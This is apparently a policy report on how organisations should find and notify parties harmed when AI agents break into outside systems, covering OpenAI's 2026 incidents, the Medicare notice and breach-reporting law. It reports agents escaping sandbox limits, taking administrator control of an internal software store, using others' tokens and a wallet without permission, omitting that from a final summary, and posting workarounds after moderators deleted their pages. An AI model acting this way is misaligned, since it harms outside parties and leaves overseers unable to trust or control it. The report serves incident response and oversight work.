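On or around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 26 May, agents also used six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if staff had asked at the time which outsiders the agents had reached, they could have identified those users more than six weeks before the break-in.

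A security tool raised another alert on 27 June, when agents were scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders linked the alert to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July, after the internal software store failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

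OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the message board mattered, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim about monitoring is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, made when it already understood the incident.

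In June and early July, responders concentrated on the damage inside OpenAI. Hacking is routine in a laboratory that tests hacking ability, and stopping a test whenever an agent scans something would make the tests useless. But before closing an alert about hacking, staff could check the outgoing traffic for connections to anyone outside the organisation. This would take much less time than a full investigation and would not require stopping the test.

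### OpenAI's search through older records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began working back, month by month, through about 50 petabytes of its training and testing records. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the company is looking for cases in which models accessed and changed websites or took actions involving passwords and other credentials. After a broad search, AI models review the results in three passes, and human investigators then examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs over half a million dollars a day. In a statement that Zahn quotes, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

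OpenAI has no practical way to filter the records without AI, but each pass can discard a real case before a person sees it. If each of the three passes kept 95% of the real cases it received, and their mistakes were independent, investigators would never see about one real case in seven. The true rate could be much better or worse, and OpenAI could measure it by mixing known incidents into the records and counting how many reach the investigators.

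Even with this budget, the search is slow. In mid-August, OpenAI found that its agents had been active on four Australian government sites in June. It did not find until 29 September that in June they had also accessed another site, which held unpublished bushfire data for New South Wales. OpenAI expects to find more cases, although a month into the review it had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

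In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had made only 27 public, Infobae reports. No court has ruled on these allegations. The figures count incidents, and a single incident can affect many organisations or none, so they don't update the earlier total of more than 100.

Outsiders can also find cases. About half the accounts that researchers linked to the German wiki edits had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", Fortune reported. Anyone can register a name like that, so the names are weak evidence of a connection to OpenAI. The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits linked to OpenAI's web addresses, which is stronger evidence.

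A list of artefacts can also go out of date. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. A search limited to the original pages would have missed it.

### When the logs have expired

Organisations don't keep logs forever, and an affected party that has noticed nothing has no reason to save them. A website that keeps its logs for 90 days would have lost the last of its June records by 28 September, the day before OpenAI discovered the New South Wales access. The site's owner would then have to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's transcript.

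The transcript can still show which files the agent requested and what the server returned, but not whether another intruder used the same opening or whether strangers copied data that the agent left somewhere public. In the July incident, agents sent some results through public text-sharing sites and Hugging Face repositories. An investigator would need those services' logs to find out who else read the results, and those logs may also have expired.

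The responsible organisation should ask likely victims and hosting services to preserve their logs as soon as it suspects its agent made contact, even if it cannot yet say what happened. Some of these requests will prove unnecessary, but saving a few weeks of logs usually takes little effort.

Sometimes the responsible organisation's own logs are missing too, so it may never identify some of the people affected. A statement that it found no evidence of further access means little unless its records would have shown that access. The organisation should say which dates and systems its records cover.

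### How far to trust the agent's own account

The summary an agent writes at the end of a run may leave out people it affected, so investigators can't rely on it to find them all. On 26 June, an OpenAI model was deploying software on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and had no funds to pay the fees. It checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough test currency, and spent some of it without the owner's permission. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that the model's final response did not mention this. OpenAI discovered it later while reviewing earlier activity. The harm was slight because the test currency had no real monetary value.

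The reasoning a model writes during a run is more useful, but it can mislead. In all four of the runs against the company with the matching domain, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real, so a search for such remarks could have found those runs. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for a scripted part of the exercise. An investigator who relied on its reasoning would have dismissed 15 real systems as part of the exercise too.

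Investigators should give more weight to records the agent could not have written or changed. The logs of a registry or an affected party usually qualify. The responsible organisation's own logs do too, unless the agent gained control of the machine that stores them, which is a real possibility after an incident like the one on 5 July. The commands and results in a transcript are the next most reliable, because the surrounding software records them as they happen. Investigators can use the model's reasoning and summary to find places to look, but they shouldn't take an address off the list just because the model believed it was simulated.

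## How should the affected parties be told?

Once the responsible organisation knows whom its agent affected, it has to send each of them a message they will read, believe and be able to act on. The best-documented attempt so far is OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI sent the notice 83 days after its agent entered Services Australia's system, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.

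### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The company uses such questions to train models to find and interpret public statistics, according to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then found a way to run commands on Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. This is plausible because the portal doesn't hold private data about individuals, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister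 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* points out.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from them, which puts the intrusion between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. Some earlier reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), give 18 June. Both dates are probably right, since it was still 18 June in the United States.

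### Where the 92 days went

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI searched its old records and documented the intrusion |
| Verification | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI checked the facts and wrote the notice |
| Delivery | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 | The email sat unread in a public inbox |
| Escalation | 11 to 19 September | 8 | The agency confirmed the flaw, took the portal offline and informed ministers |

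OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August but may have found it earlier, so verification could have taken longer than 29 days. Either way, OpenAI accounted for about 90% of the total delay. An organisation can shorten discovery only by searching old records faster or catching the agent at the time. Verification is easier to shorten, because by then the organisation knows whom to contact.

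The email arrived in the agency's public inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, at 2.12 pm on Friday, during what the documents call a "daily sweep". Gallagher said that the inbox receives a lot of spam and that the agency checks it once a day, according to Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026). A daily check should have caught the email sooner, so staff either overlooked it once or left a longer gap than usual. The agency needs a better way to receive urgent reports, but the wait in the inbox added less than 2% to the total delay.

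After the weekend, the agency's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September with help from penetration testers, who test systems by attacking them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5.26 pm. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 pm, more than five and a half days after OpenAI sent its email.

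The news took another four days to pass up through the government. The delay probably made little difference to the repair, but it left ministers with less time to prepare for publicity. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff saw news coverage of OpenAI's timetable for publishing incidents and asked the agency whether the company was about to announce this one. OpenAI could have kept staff from having to guess by including its publication plans in the notice.

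### What was wrong with the email

OpenAI began its five-paragraph email by reporting "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The company then explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions, recommended that the agency investigate the flaw, and offered a briefing.

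A hurried reader could easily take this for a routine tip about a software flaw, and Services Australia's staff treated it much like one. They spent two working days confirming that the flaw was real, then rated the incident "low" impact. The documents don't prove that different wording would have produced a faster response, but "our AI agent broke into your server on 19 June" would have been much harder to misread.

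OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already set out a procedure for reporting flaws in other people's software, and the Medicare email seems to have been modelled on it. Under the policy, staff validate each finding, a security engineer reviews the report, and the company prefers to send it to the recipient's security inbox. This is sensible for a flaw that nobody has used, because software maintainers receive many worthless reports. But once an agent has used the flaw, the owner has an intrusion to investigate and needs to know what the agent took. The policy says reports typically cover the flaw's impact, the affected versions and how to reproduce it.

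Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave an explanation that fits this reading to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The email also contained a serious error. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". OpenAI apologised and gave a fuller account on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's extracts from it list credentials among the things the model retrieved. On 18 September, officials had repeated in a written briefing for the minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials. An agency that believed this would have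 no reason to rotate them. OpenAI may have corrected the mistake privately before 28 September, but its notice was inaccurate even after 29 days of checking.

OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to help word and format the email, according to a source quoted by the Guardian and relayed in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. People reviewed the final text and sent it. Kwon had told the inquiry that he didn't think anyone had used AI for the email, but that the company would check. Nothing suggests that AI drafting caused the error about credentials. Using AI to draft a notice is reasonable if somebody checks every factual claim against the transcript before sending it.

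### The government's objections

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI delivered the news. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet these requirements. OpenAI could have told the government on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles. That meeting took place at least 20 days after OpenAI had documented the intrusion and nine days before it sent the email.

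OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported. At the inquiry, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the people affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the intrusion might never have come to light without the email. If so, the agency would have left the flaw open to other intruders had it not been notified.

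Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another case within 48 hours. KBC attributes this speed to real-time monitoring of models in training. But Kwon was probably referring to the bushfire data site, where OpenAI discovered the access months after it happened. If so, the 48 hours ran from the discovery, and the improvement came from sending the notice sooner after that.

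### Anthropic's notices

Anthropic sent notices to the affected organisations much faster, on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying its three incidents. By 30 July, it was working with two of the organisations on repairs but was still trying to reach the third.

Three days is much better than 29, but the comparison slightly favours Anthropic, which had three organisations to contact, while OpenAI was searching billions of runs and had far more people to notify. Quick notice also can't make up for slow discovery, though it prevents further delay. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for at least 85 days, compared with at most 54 for the Medicare intrusion.

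Anthropic had only three organisations to contact and the resources of a large AI company, but after three days one of them had not answered its notice. A plan that lists only one email address for each affected party will fail fairly often.

### What to put in the notice

The recipient may never have heard of the responsible organisation, and may be reading the notice on a phone at the weekend. They need enough information to protect themselves before they understand the whole incident. The notice should include:

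- that an AI agent did it, and which organisation was running the agent
- when it happened, with the time zone
- which systems, accounts and files the agent touched
- what the agent copied, and where the copies are now
- what it may have left behind, such as accounts, files or open connections
- indicators
- any steps the recipient should take immediately
- what the sender has not yet established
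- the name of a person who can answer questions, and how to reach them

The time zone matters because a technician looking for the Medicare intrusion under 18 June in a log kept in Australian time would have searched the wrong day. Indicators also matter because recipients check the sender's account against their own evidence. On 18 September, Services Australia's staff were still reviewing logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had reported.

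In this invented case, a car parts distributor called Harrowby Parts uses an agent to compare prices. The agent finds a password in a public file on the website of a small retailer, Tansley Tools, and uses it to log in to the retailer's stock system.

> This is our first notice, sent on 5 March at 18:00 UTC, and some details may change. An AI agent run by Harrowby Parts logged in to the Tansley Tools stock system without your permission on 3 March, between 14:05 and 14:50 UTC. We discovered this today and have stopped the agent. **Please change the password for "warehouse-admin", the account the agent used, today.** Please also disable "hp-export", an account it created, and save your server logs from 1 February onwards before anything deletes them. The agent downloaded a file containing the names and email addresses of 212 customers. We have restricted access to our copy and will delete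 it when you ask us to. We have not yet checked whether the agent sent the file anywhere else. The agent connected from the address 203.0.113.24. We do not know whether it entered your system before 3 March, or whether anyone else has used the same password. Priya Nair, our head of operations, is responsible for this incident and will take your call at any hour. She can also tell you where the agent found the password. To check that this message is genuine, find our main number yourself and ask for her. We will not ask you to send us a password, open an attachment or install anything. We will write again by 18:00 UTC on 7 March, even if we have learned nothing new.

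Harrowby leaves out the location of the password file because other people may read the inbox. For the same reason, OpenAI was right not to put every technical detail in its first email, provided someone at the agency could get the rest quickly. In the Medicare case, the ASD helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, 12 days after the email, although the agency had already spoken to the company on the 19th. A named contact whom the agency could phone could have answered its questions on the first day.

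Harrowby also avoids saying it has found "no evidence" of further copying, because it hasn't looked. Recipients tend to take this phrase as reassurance and, as the briefing to the Australian minister shows, repeat it to others.

A notice to an individual can be shorter. The teacher who built the chemistry wiki would mainly need to know which pages the agents edited, whether they can still log in, and who will help remove the edits. Someone whose access token an agent used needs to know which token to cancel and what the agent did with it. The organisation can send technical evidence later, when the recipient asks for it or finds someone to read it.

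### Choosing a channel

Sending an email does not ensure that anyone reads it. *Australia's telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* (Muzaffar, 2025) describes a case that did not involve AI. In September 2025, the telecom company Optus emailed reports of a failure of Australia's emergency phone line to a government address that officials had phased out a week earlier. Nobody read the emails there for more than a day. Optus had copied one of them to a member of the communications minister's staff, but the minister did not hear about the failure until the next day.

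An organisation should treat a notice as delivered only when a person at the other end has acknowledged it. It can email the recipient's published security contact and telephone the same day. If nobody has responded after 24 hours, staff can try a senior manager, the legal department or the company that hosts the affected system. They should record each attempt so that colleagues can see who has been told what.

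The security inbox is still worth using because the people who read it usually understand the technical details and can start work without waiting for a manager. It fails when nobody watches it closely or when the notice also needs a decision from someone more senior, such as whether to take a public service offline. A large organisation should normally receive the notice through both its security staff and its leadership. Kwon acknowledged this when he said that several parts of a government need to hear about an incident.

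Another possible route is through a national cyber response team, a public body that receives incident reports and helps organisations respond. The United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and in Australia the ASD does similar work. OpenAI's policy on software flaws already allowed staff to share reports with such bodies in certain circumstances. During the Medicare incident, the ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the day after it learned of the intrusion, so copying the ASD into the first email might well have saved several days.

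OpenAI's agents had also been active on the sites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Each body could see only what had happened on its own system, but a national team could have connected the reports and warned other agencies.

For government bodies, hospitals and essential services, contacting the national team at the same time as the owner makes sense. For a small business, the responsible organisation should usually try the owner first, because some owners will not want the authorities to know about a break-in before they do. If the owner does not answer several attempts over three days, the risk of leaving the system exposed usually justifies contacting the national team anyway. An activist group that fears its own government is an exception, and contacting its hosting provider may be a safer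 way to reach it.

If the sender has only an affected party's IP address, it can use a public register to find the abuse contact at the cloud or internet provider responsible for that address. It can send the provider the address, the times of the incident and a notice to forward to the customer, who can then remain anonymous. It should also ask the provider to confirm that it has forwarded the notice. Domain registrars, which sell web addresses, can often forward messages in the same way.

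A package registry or online service can sometimes act before the affected person reads a notice. If an agent has used someone's access token, for example, the service can cancel the token and show the owner an explanation the next time they log in. Even when the registry or service delivers the notice, the responsible organisation should write it, because only that organisation knows what the agent did.

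### How can the recipient tell that the notice is real?

A genuine notice looks a lot like a phishing email, in which a fraudster poses as a trustworthy sender to steal a password or install malware. The notice comes from a stranger, reports a break-in and asks for urgent action, so an employee who ignores it may be following their security training.

To check that a notice is genuine, the recipient can find the sender's main telephone number independently, ring it and ask for the person named in the notice. This works only if the switchboard staff know about the incident and someone answers outside office hours. The sender can also publish a reference number on its website, without the recipient's name, for the recipient to check against the notice. In some cases, the national response team can confirm that it has spoken to the sender.

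Details that match the recipient's own logs help confirm that an incident happened, but they don't prove who sent the notice. If Tansley finds that someone used its "warehouse-admin" account at 14:05 on 3 March, as the email says, it knows the intrusion happened. But the email may not be from Harrowby, because a criminal who carried out the intrusion would know the same details.

It is safest to ask recipients only for steps that do no harm if the notice is fake, such as saving logs or changing a password through the system's usual settings page. They can do both before anyone has verified the sender. Following a link, installing a cleanup tool or giving the sender access to a server should wait.

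### Notify early or verify first?

The organisation has good reasons to check before sending a notice. A false alarm takes up the recipient's time and may lead them to shut down a working service. A notice sent to the wrong company can reveal somebody else's security problem, especially when a cloud address has passed from one customer to another. Early figures can also be badly wrong. In its first email about the emergency line fault, Optus reported 10 affected calls, but the true number was more than 600, and three people died.

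But some facts can't be verified without the recipient's help. OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration files and survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system. IT-Online reports that OpenAI could not establish how much of this material was meant to be accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies. Someone at the agency might have answered the question in an afternoon, which OpenAI could not have done by studying the transcript for more weeks.

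The choice between sending a notice now and waiting for certainty depends partly on how long the wait would be. Suppose a false alarm wastes ten hours of the recipient's work, and each day of delay in a real case adds one hour to the repair. Staff are 80% sure that their agent got into the recipient's systems. Sending the notice now wastes two hours on average, because there is a 20% chance of a false alarm. Waiting 29 days to be certain adds about 23 hours of repair work on average. With these figures, sending the notice immediately would be better than a 29-day wait even if staff were only 30% sure.

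Waiting one day adds less than an hour of lost time on average, so a day of checking is worthwhile if it can settle the matter. The figures are invented, and real losses don't grow this steadily. A stolen password might cause no harm for a month, or a great deal in the first hour. Still, a short check is usually reasonable, while a month of checking is very hard to justify once the organisation has good evidence of an intrusion.

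Sending notice in stages can resolve most of the remaining difficulty. The responsible organisation would send the first notice within 24 hours of finding good evidence that its agent had entered, changed or slowed someone else's system. In that time, staff would confirm that the agent was theirs, verify who owned the affected system, and decide what the recipient should do immediately. If they could not identify the owner in time, they would send the notice through the hosting provider.

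The organisation would send a second notice within three days of the first, with the indicators of compromise and a list of what the agent touched and copied. It would send later notices on the dates promised, each with the changes since the last. When a correction affects something the recipient may already have acted on, such as whether the agent took credentials, the organisation should telephone as well as write.

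Twenty-four hours is a demanding target. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, and OpenAI took up to 48 hours in New South Wales under its improved practice. However, a first notice can contain much less than a full report, and staff can prepare most of the wording before any incident. The organisation would also have to meet any deadlines the law sets for particular recipients.

An organisation with 100 affected parties may be unable to contact them all in a day. It should start with those who can still prevent harm, such as the owner of a password that still works or a website whose logs are about to expire. The owner of a public page that an agent only edited can wait a little longer. Services Australia belonged high on such a list because its portal still had a flaw that let strangers run commands on a government server, which makes OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling it harder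 to defend.

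## Does the law require the organisation to tell them?

An organisation could skip most of the notices described so far without clearly breaking any law. As of December 2026, data breach laws generally put the duty to notify on whoever held the data, and the new AI rules require reports to regulators. Neither clearly requires an organisation to tell outsiders that its agent broke into their systems. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to do it, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

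### Data breach law starts with the holder of the data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a controller that suffers a breach must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people whose data it held if the risk to them is high.

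If an agent copies a shop's customer records, the shop is the controller under the GDPR. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. A shop that hasn't detected the copying therefore doesn't yet have to notify anyone. Its poor monitoring may break the GDPR's security rules, but that doesn't help the customers find out about the breach.

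Washington State has a similar law. The Washington State Attorney General's Office explains in *Policy Look* that businesses, individuals and public agencies must notify residents if someone acquires their data without authorisation and this puts them at risk of harm. The Office gives the deadline as 30 days after discovery. According to its 2024 report, the Office must also be notified if the breach affects more than 500 residents. The statute defines personal information quite narrowly. A name with a full date of birth counts, but a name with only an email address does not.

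Both laws also cover cases where someone other than the data's owner learns of the breach first. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay, however small the risk. In Washington, a business that "maintains or possesses" personal information it doesn't own must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. These rules suit a payroll firm or a hosting company, which has a contract with the owner. A laboratory whose agent broke into a stranger's database also knows about the breach, but it has no contract with the database's owner.

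### Does copying the data create new duties?

The organisation may have duties of its own once its agent has copied personal data. Legal 500 advises organisations that develop or deploy a rogue agent to check their exposure under privacy and cybersecurity reporting rules.

Storing personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so a laboratory with a copied customer table in its transcripts might itself be a controller. It chose to run the agent, set the task and built the system that stores the results. The laboratory could object that nobody there decided to collect the data, but that objection gets much weaker once staff have found the table, because from then on they decide whether to keep it, for what purpose and who can see it.

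If the laboratory is a controller, Article 14 may matter more than the breach rules. It requires a controller that did not get personal data from the people concerned to inform them within a month and say where the data came from. A controller is exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but a laboratory with several hundred email addresses would struggle to claim that. On this reading, the laboratory would have to tell the customers but might not have to tell the company that had held their data.

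The GDPR may not apply to the laboratory at all. It covers processing connected with an organisation's establishment in the EU, and some processing by organisations based elsewhere, mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American laboratory with a Dublin office could argue that a test it ran in San Francisco had nothing to do with that office. How these rules apply to an agent's intrusion is largely untested.

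The law is clearer if the data then leaks from the laboratory. For example, if an outsider gets into the stored transcripts and the laboratory is a controller under the GDPR, the laboratory has suffered its own breach and has a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting it.

Washington's rule about data that a business "possesses" comes closest to imposing a direct duty. Read literally, it could require a laboratory holding a copied table to tell the table's owner immediately. But the statute defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of information that the business itself maintained, and the laboratory was not maintaining the table's data when its agent copied it. A court would probably prefer this narrower reading, under which the rule would not apply to the laboratory.

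### The AI rules send reports to regulators

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these general-purpose models can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which both laws define mainly by how much computing power was used to train them.

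| Rule and status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Mostly outside the Act before release |
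| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Unclear for unreleased models |
| EU code of practice (in force for signatories) | The same kinds of harm, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for most other serious harm; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The same as Article 55 | Unclear for unreleased models |
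| California SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Closely follows California's list | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Covered |

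None of these rules requires the developer to tell the affected party. Under the code, a report should describe the harm and identify the victim or affected group, so the AI Office could learn of an intrusion at a company before the company does. The code does not require the AI Office to inform the victim. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, so an affected party could not obtain one through a records request.

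The code is the most likely of the five to cover an agent's break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that OpenAI has signed the full code and that the code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware. It also says that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. There was probably no personal data breach either, so the wiki's moderators would have no legal right to an explanation under any of the rules discussed here.

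The main uncertainty in Europe is whether a company must report incidents that happen during internal testing. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, apart from planned tests in real-world conditions. A test meant to stay inside a sandbox wouldn't normally count as a real-world test. However, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and later development by the same company as part of the same model. A company might therefore have to report an incident involving an experimental version of a released model, but might not have to report one involving an entirely new model.

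California's law clearly covers internal use, but it sets a very high threshold. Catastrophic harm means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring it out, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents' conduct before the Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but an ordinary intrusion would not.

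These rules also do not cover most companies that use agents. Harrowby Parts, the invented distributor whose agent logged in to a retailer's stock system, did not develop a model, so it would not have to report the incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the code. If its agent was not a high-risk system, Article 73 would not apply either, even after the postponed rules take effect. Harrowby would have to rely on data breach law to work out what it had to report.

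### Four hundred rows from a Dutch company

This invented case resembles one of Anthropic's incidents. On 1 December 2026, a Californian laboratory tests an agent that mistakes a Dutch travel company for the test's fictional target. The agent guesses a password and copies 400 rows containing customers' names, email addresses and full dates of birth. Thirty of the customers live in Washington. The laboratory finds the intrusion in its transcripts on Monday 14 December. The travel company has not noticed it.

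The laboratory has signed the EU code and reasonably decides that the intrusion counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, although it could argue that 400 rows are too few to make it serious or that the model was still in testing. Its report is due at the AI Office by 19 December. It does not have to report under SB 53, because nobody died and no catastrophe occurred, or under the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

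If the laboratory sends only that report, the Dutch company still doesn't know about the breach, so its own duties do not begin. If the laboratory also emails the company convincing evidence on 15 December, the company has until about 18 December to notify the Dutch data protection authority. The company might therefore have to report the breach before the laboratory does.

The company must also decide whether the risk is high enough to tell its customers. The European guidance allows a controller to consider whether it can trust the recipient of the data, so the laboratory's promise to delete its copy may lower the assessed risk. But the company has not dealt with the laboratory before, and the laboratory has just broken into its systems. The company would want to know who had seen the transcripts and whether the agent had sent the table elsewhere.

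The 30 customers in Washington are also entitled to a notice within 30 days if the company does business in the state and the breach puts them at risk of harm. The Attorney General's Office does not need to be notified, because 30 customers is below its threshold of 500. If the GDPR applies to the laboratory, it may have to give all 400 customers an explanation under Article 14.

The customers' chance of hearing anything therefore depends mainly on whether the laboratory sends an email that no law clearly requires.

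### What Washington and Australia propose

In an annual data breach report issued on 9 November, Washington's attorney general urged lawmakers to require businesses and organisations that use AI to tell residents if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation (Riley, 2026). Such a law could close part of this gap.

The proposal would be broader than existing law in one respect, because it would cover an agent that accesses a record without acquiring a copy. It would also put the duty to notify on the user of the AI, which might include an organisation whose agent enters someone else's database. But lawmakers could interpret it more narrowly, as a rule for a business whose own AI tool opens customer files that it should not, so a statute would need to specify which cases it covers. The proposal requires notice to residents, so it would not necessarily help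 a company that lost trade secrets or a wiki whose pages an agent rewrote.

Australia's proposals came from a review of the Medicare intrusion. When the government received OpenAI's notice in September, officials told the responsible minister in a written briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications, as Information Age reported from the released documents. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents.

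The Australian government will make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the review recommendations it has accepted create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government expects to announce further details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A new regulator could then impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify the government "rapidly".

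Including misaligned behaviour would make the Australian duty wider than the European code, and the duty could then cover a case like the German wiki. However, every account of the plan describes notice to the government. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), for instance, lists "mandatory notification of incidents to the government" among the new standards and mentions no notice to anyone else. This made little difference in the Medicare case because the affected party was a government agency. If the agent had entered a private clinic's system instead, the same rule would require notice only to the government, and the clinic would depend on somebody passing the message on.

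### Should there be a direct duty?

The strongest reason for a direct duty is that the responsible organisation may be the only one that knows about the intrusion. A regulator could forward the report, but it would first have to find the right person in a company it may never have dealt with.

Legislators could extend the processor's existing duty so that an organisation must tell a system's owner without undue delay when it has good evidence that its agent entered, changed or slowed that system. The owner would still decide whether to notify its customers, which makes sense because it usually knows whose data it held and how sensitive that data was.

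To reduce the risk that a deadline backed by penalties leads to premature notices, a direct duty could follow the GDPR, which lets controllers provide information in phases and explain any delay beyond 72 hours. It could penalise unreasonable delay but not an honest mistake in the first notice. If OpenAI had had 72 hours from 12 August, by which date it had documented the Medicare intrusion, its notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to the agency. Those 72 hours should have been enough to establish the basic facts.

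Self-incrimination is a harder problem. By sending a notice, the organisation admits that its agent entered a computer without permission, and an employee who had ignored warnings might fear prosecution. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies. A company therefore could not normally refuse to send the notice on that ground, though an engineer legally required to sign it might be able to refuse.

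Germany's data protection law already offers a partial solution by barring prosecutors from using a GDPR breach notification against the person who had to make it, unless that person consents. The Australian review suggests similar protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny quotes the review as calling these "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict how agencies can use information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies making timely reports are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

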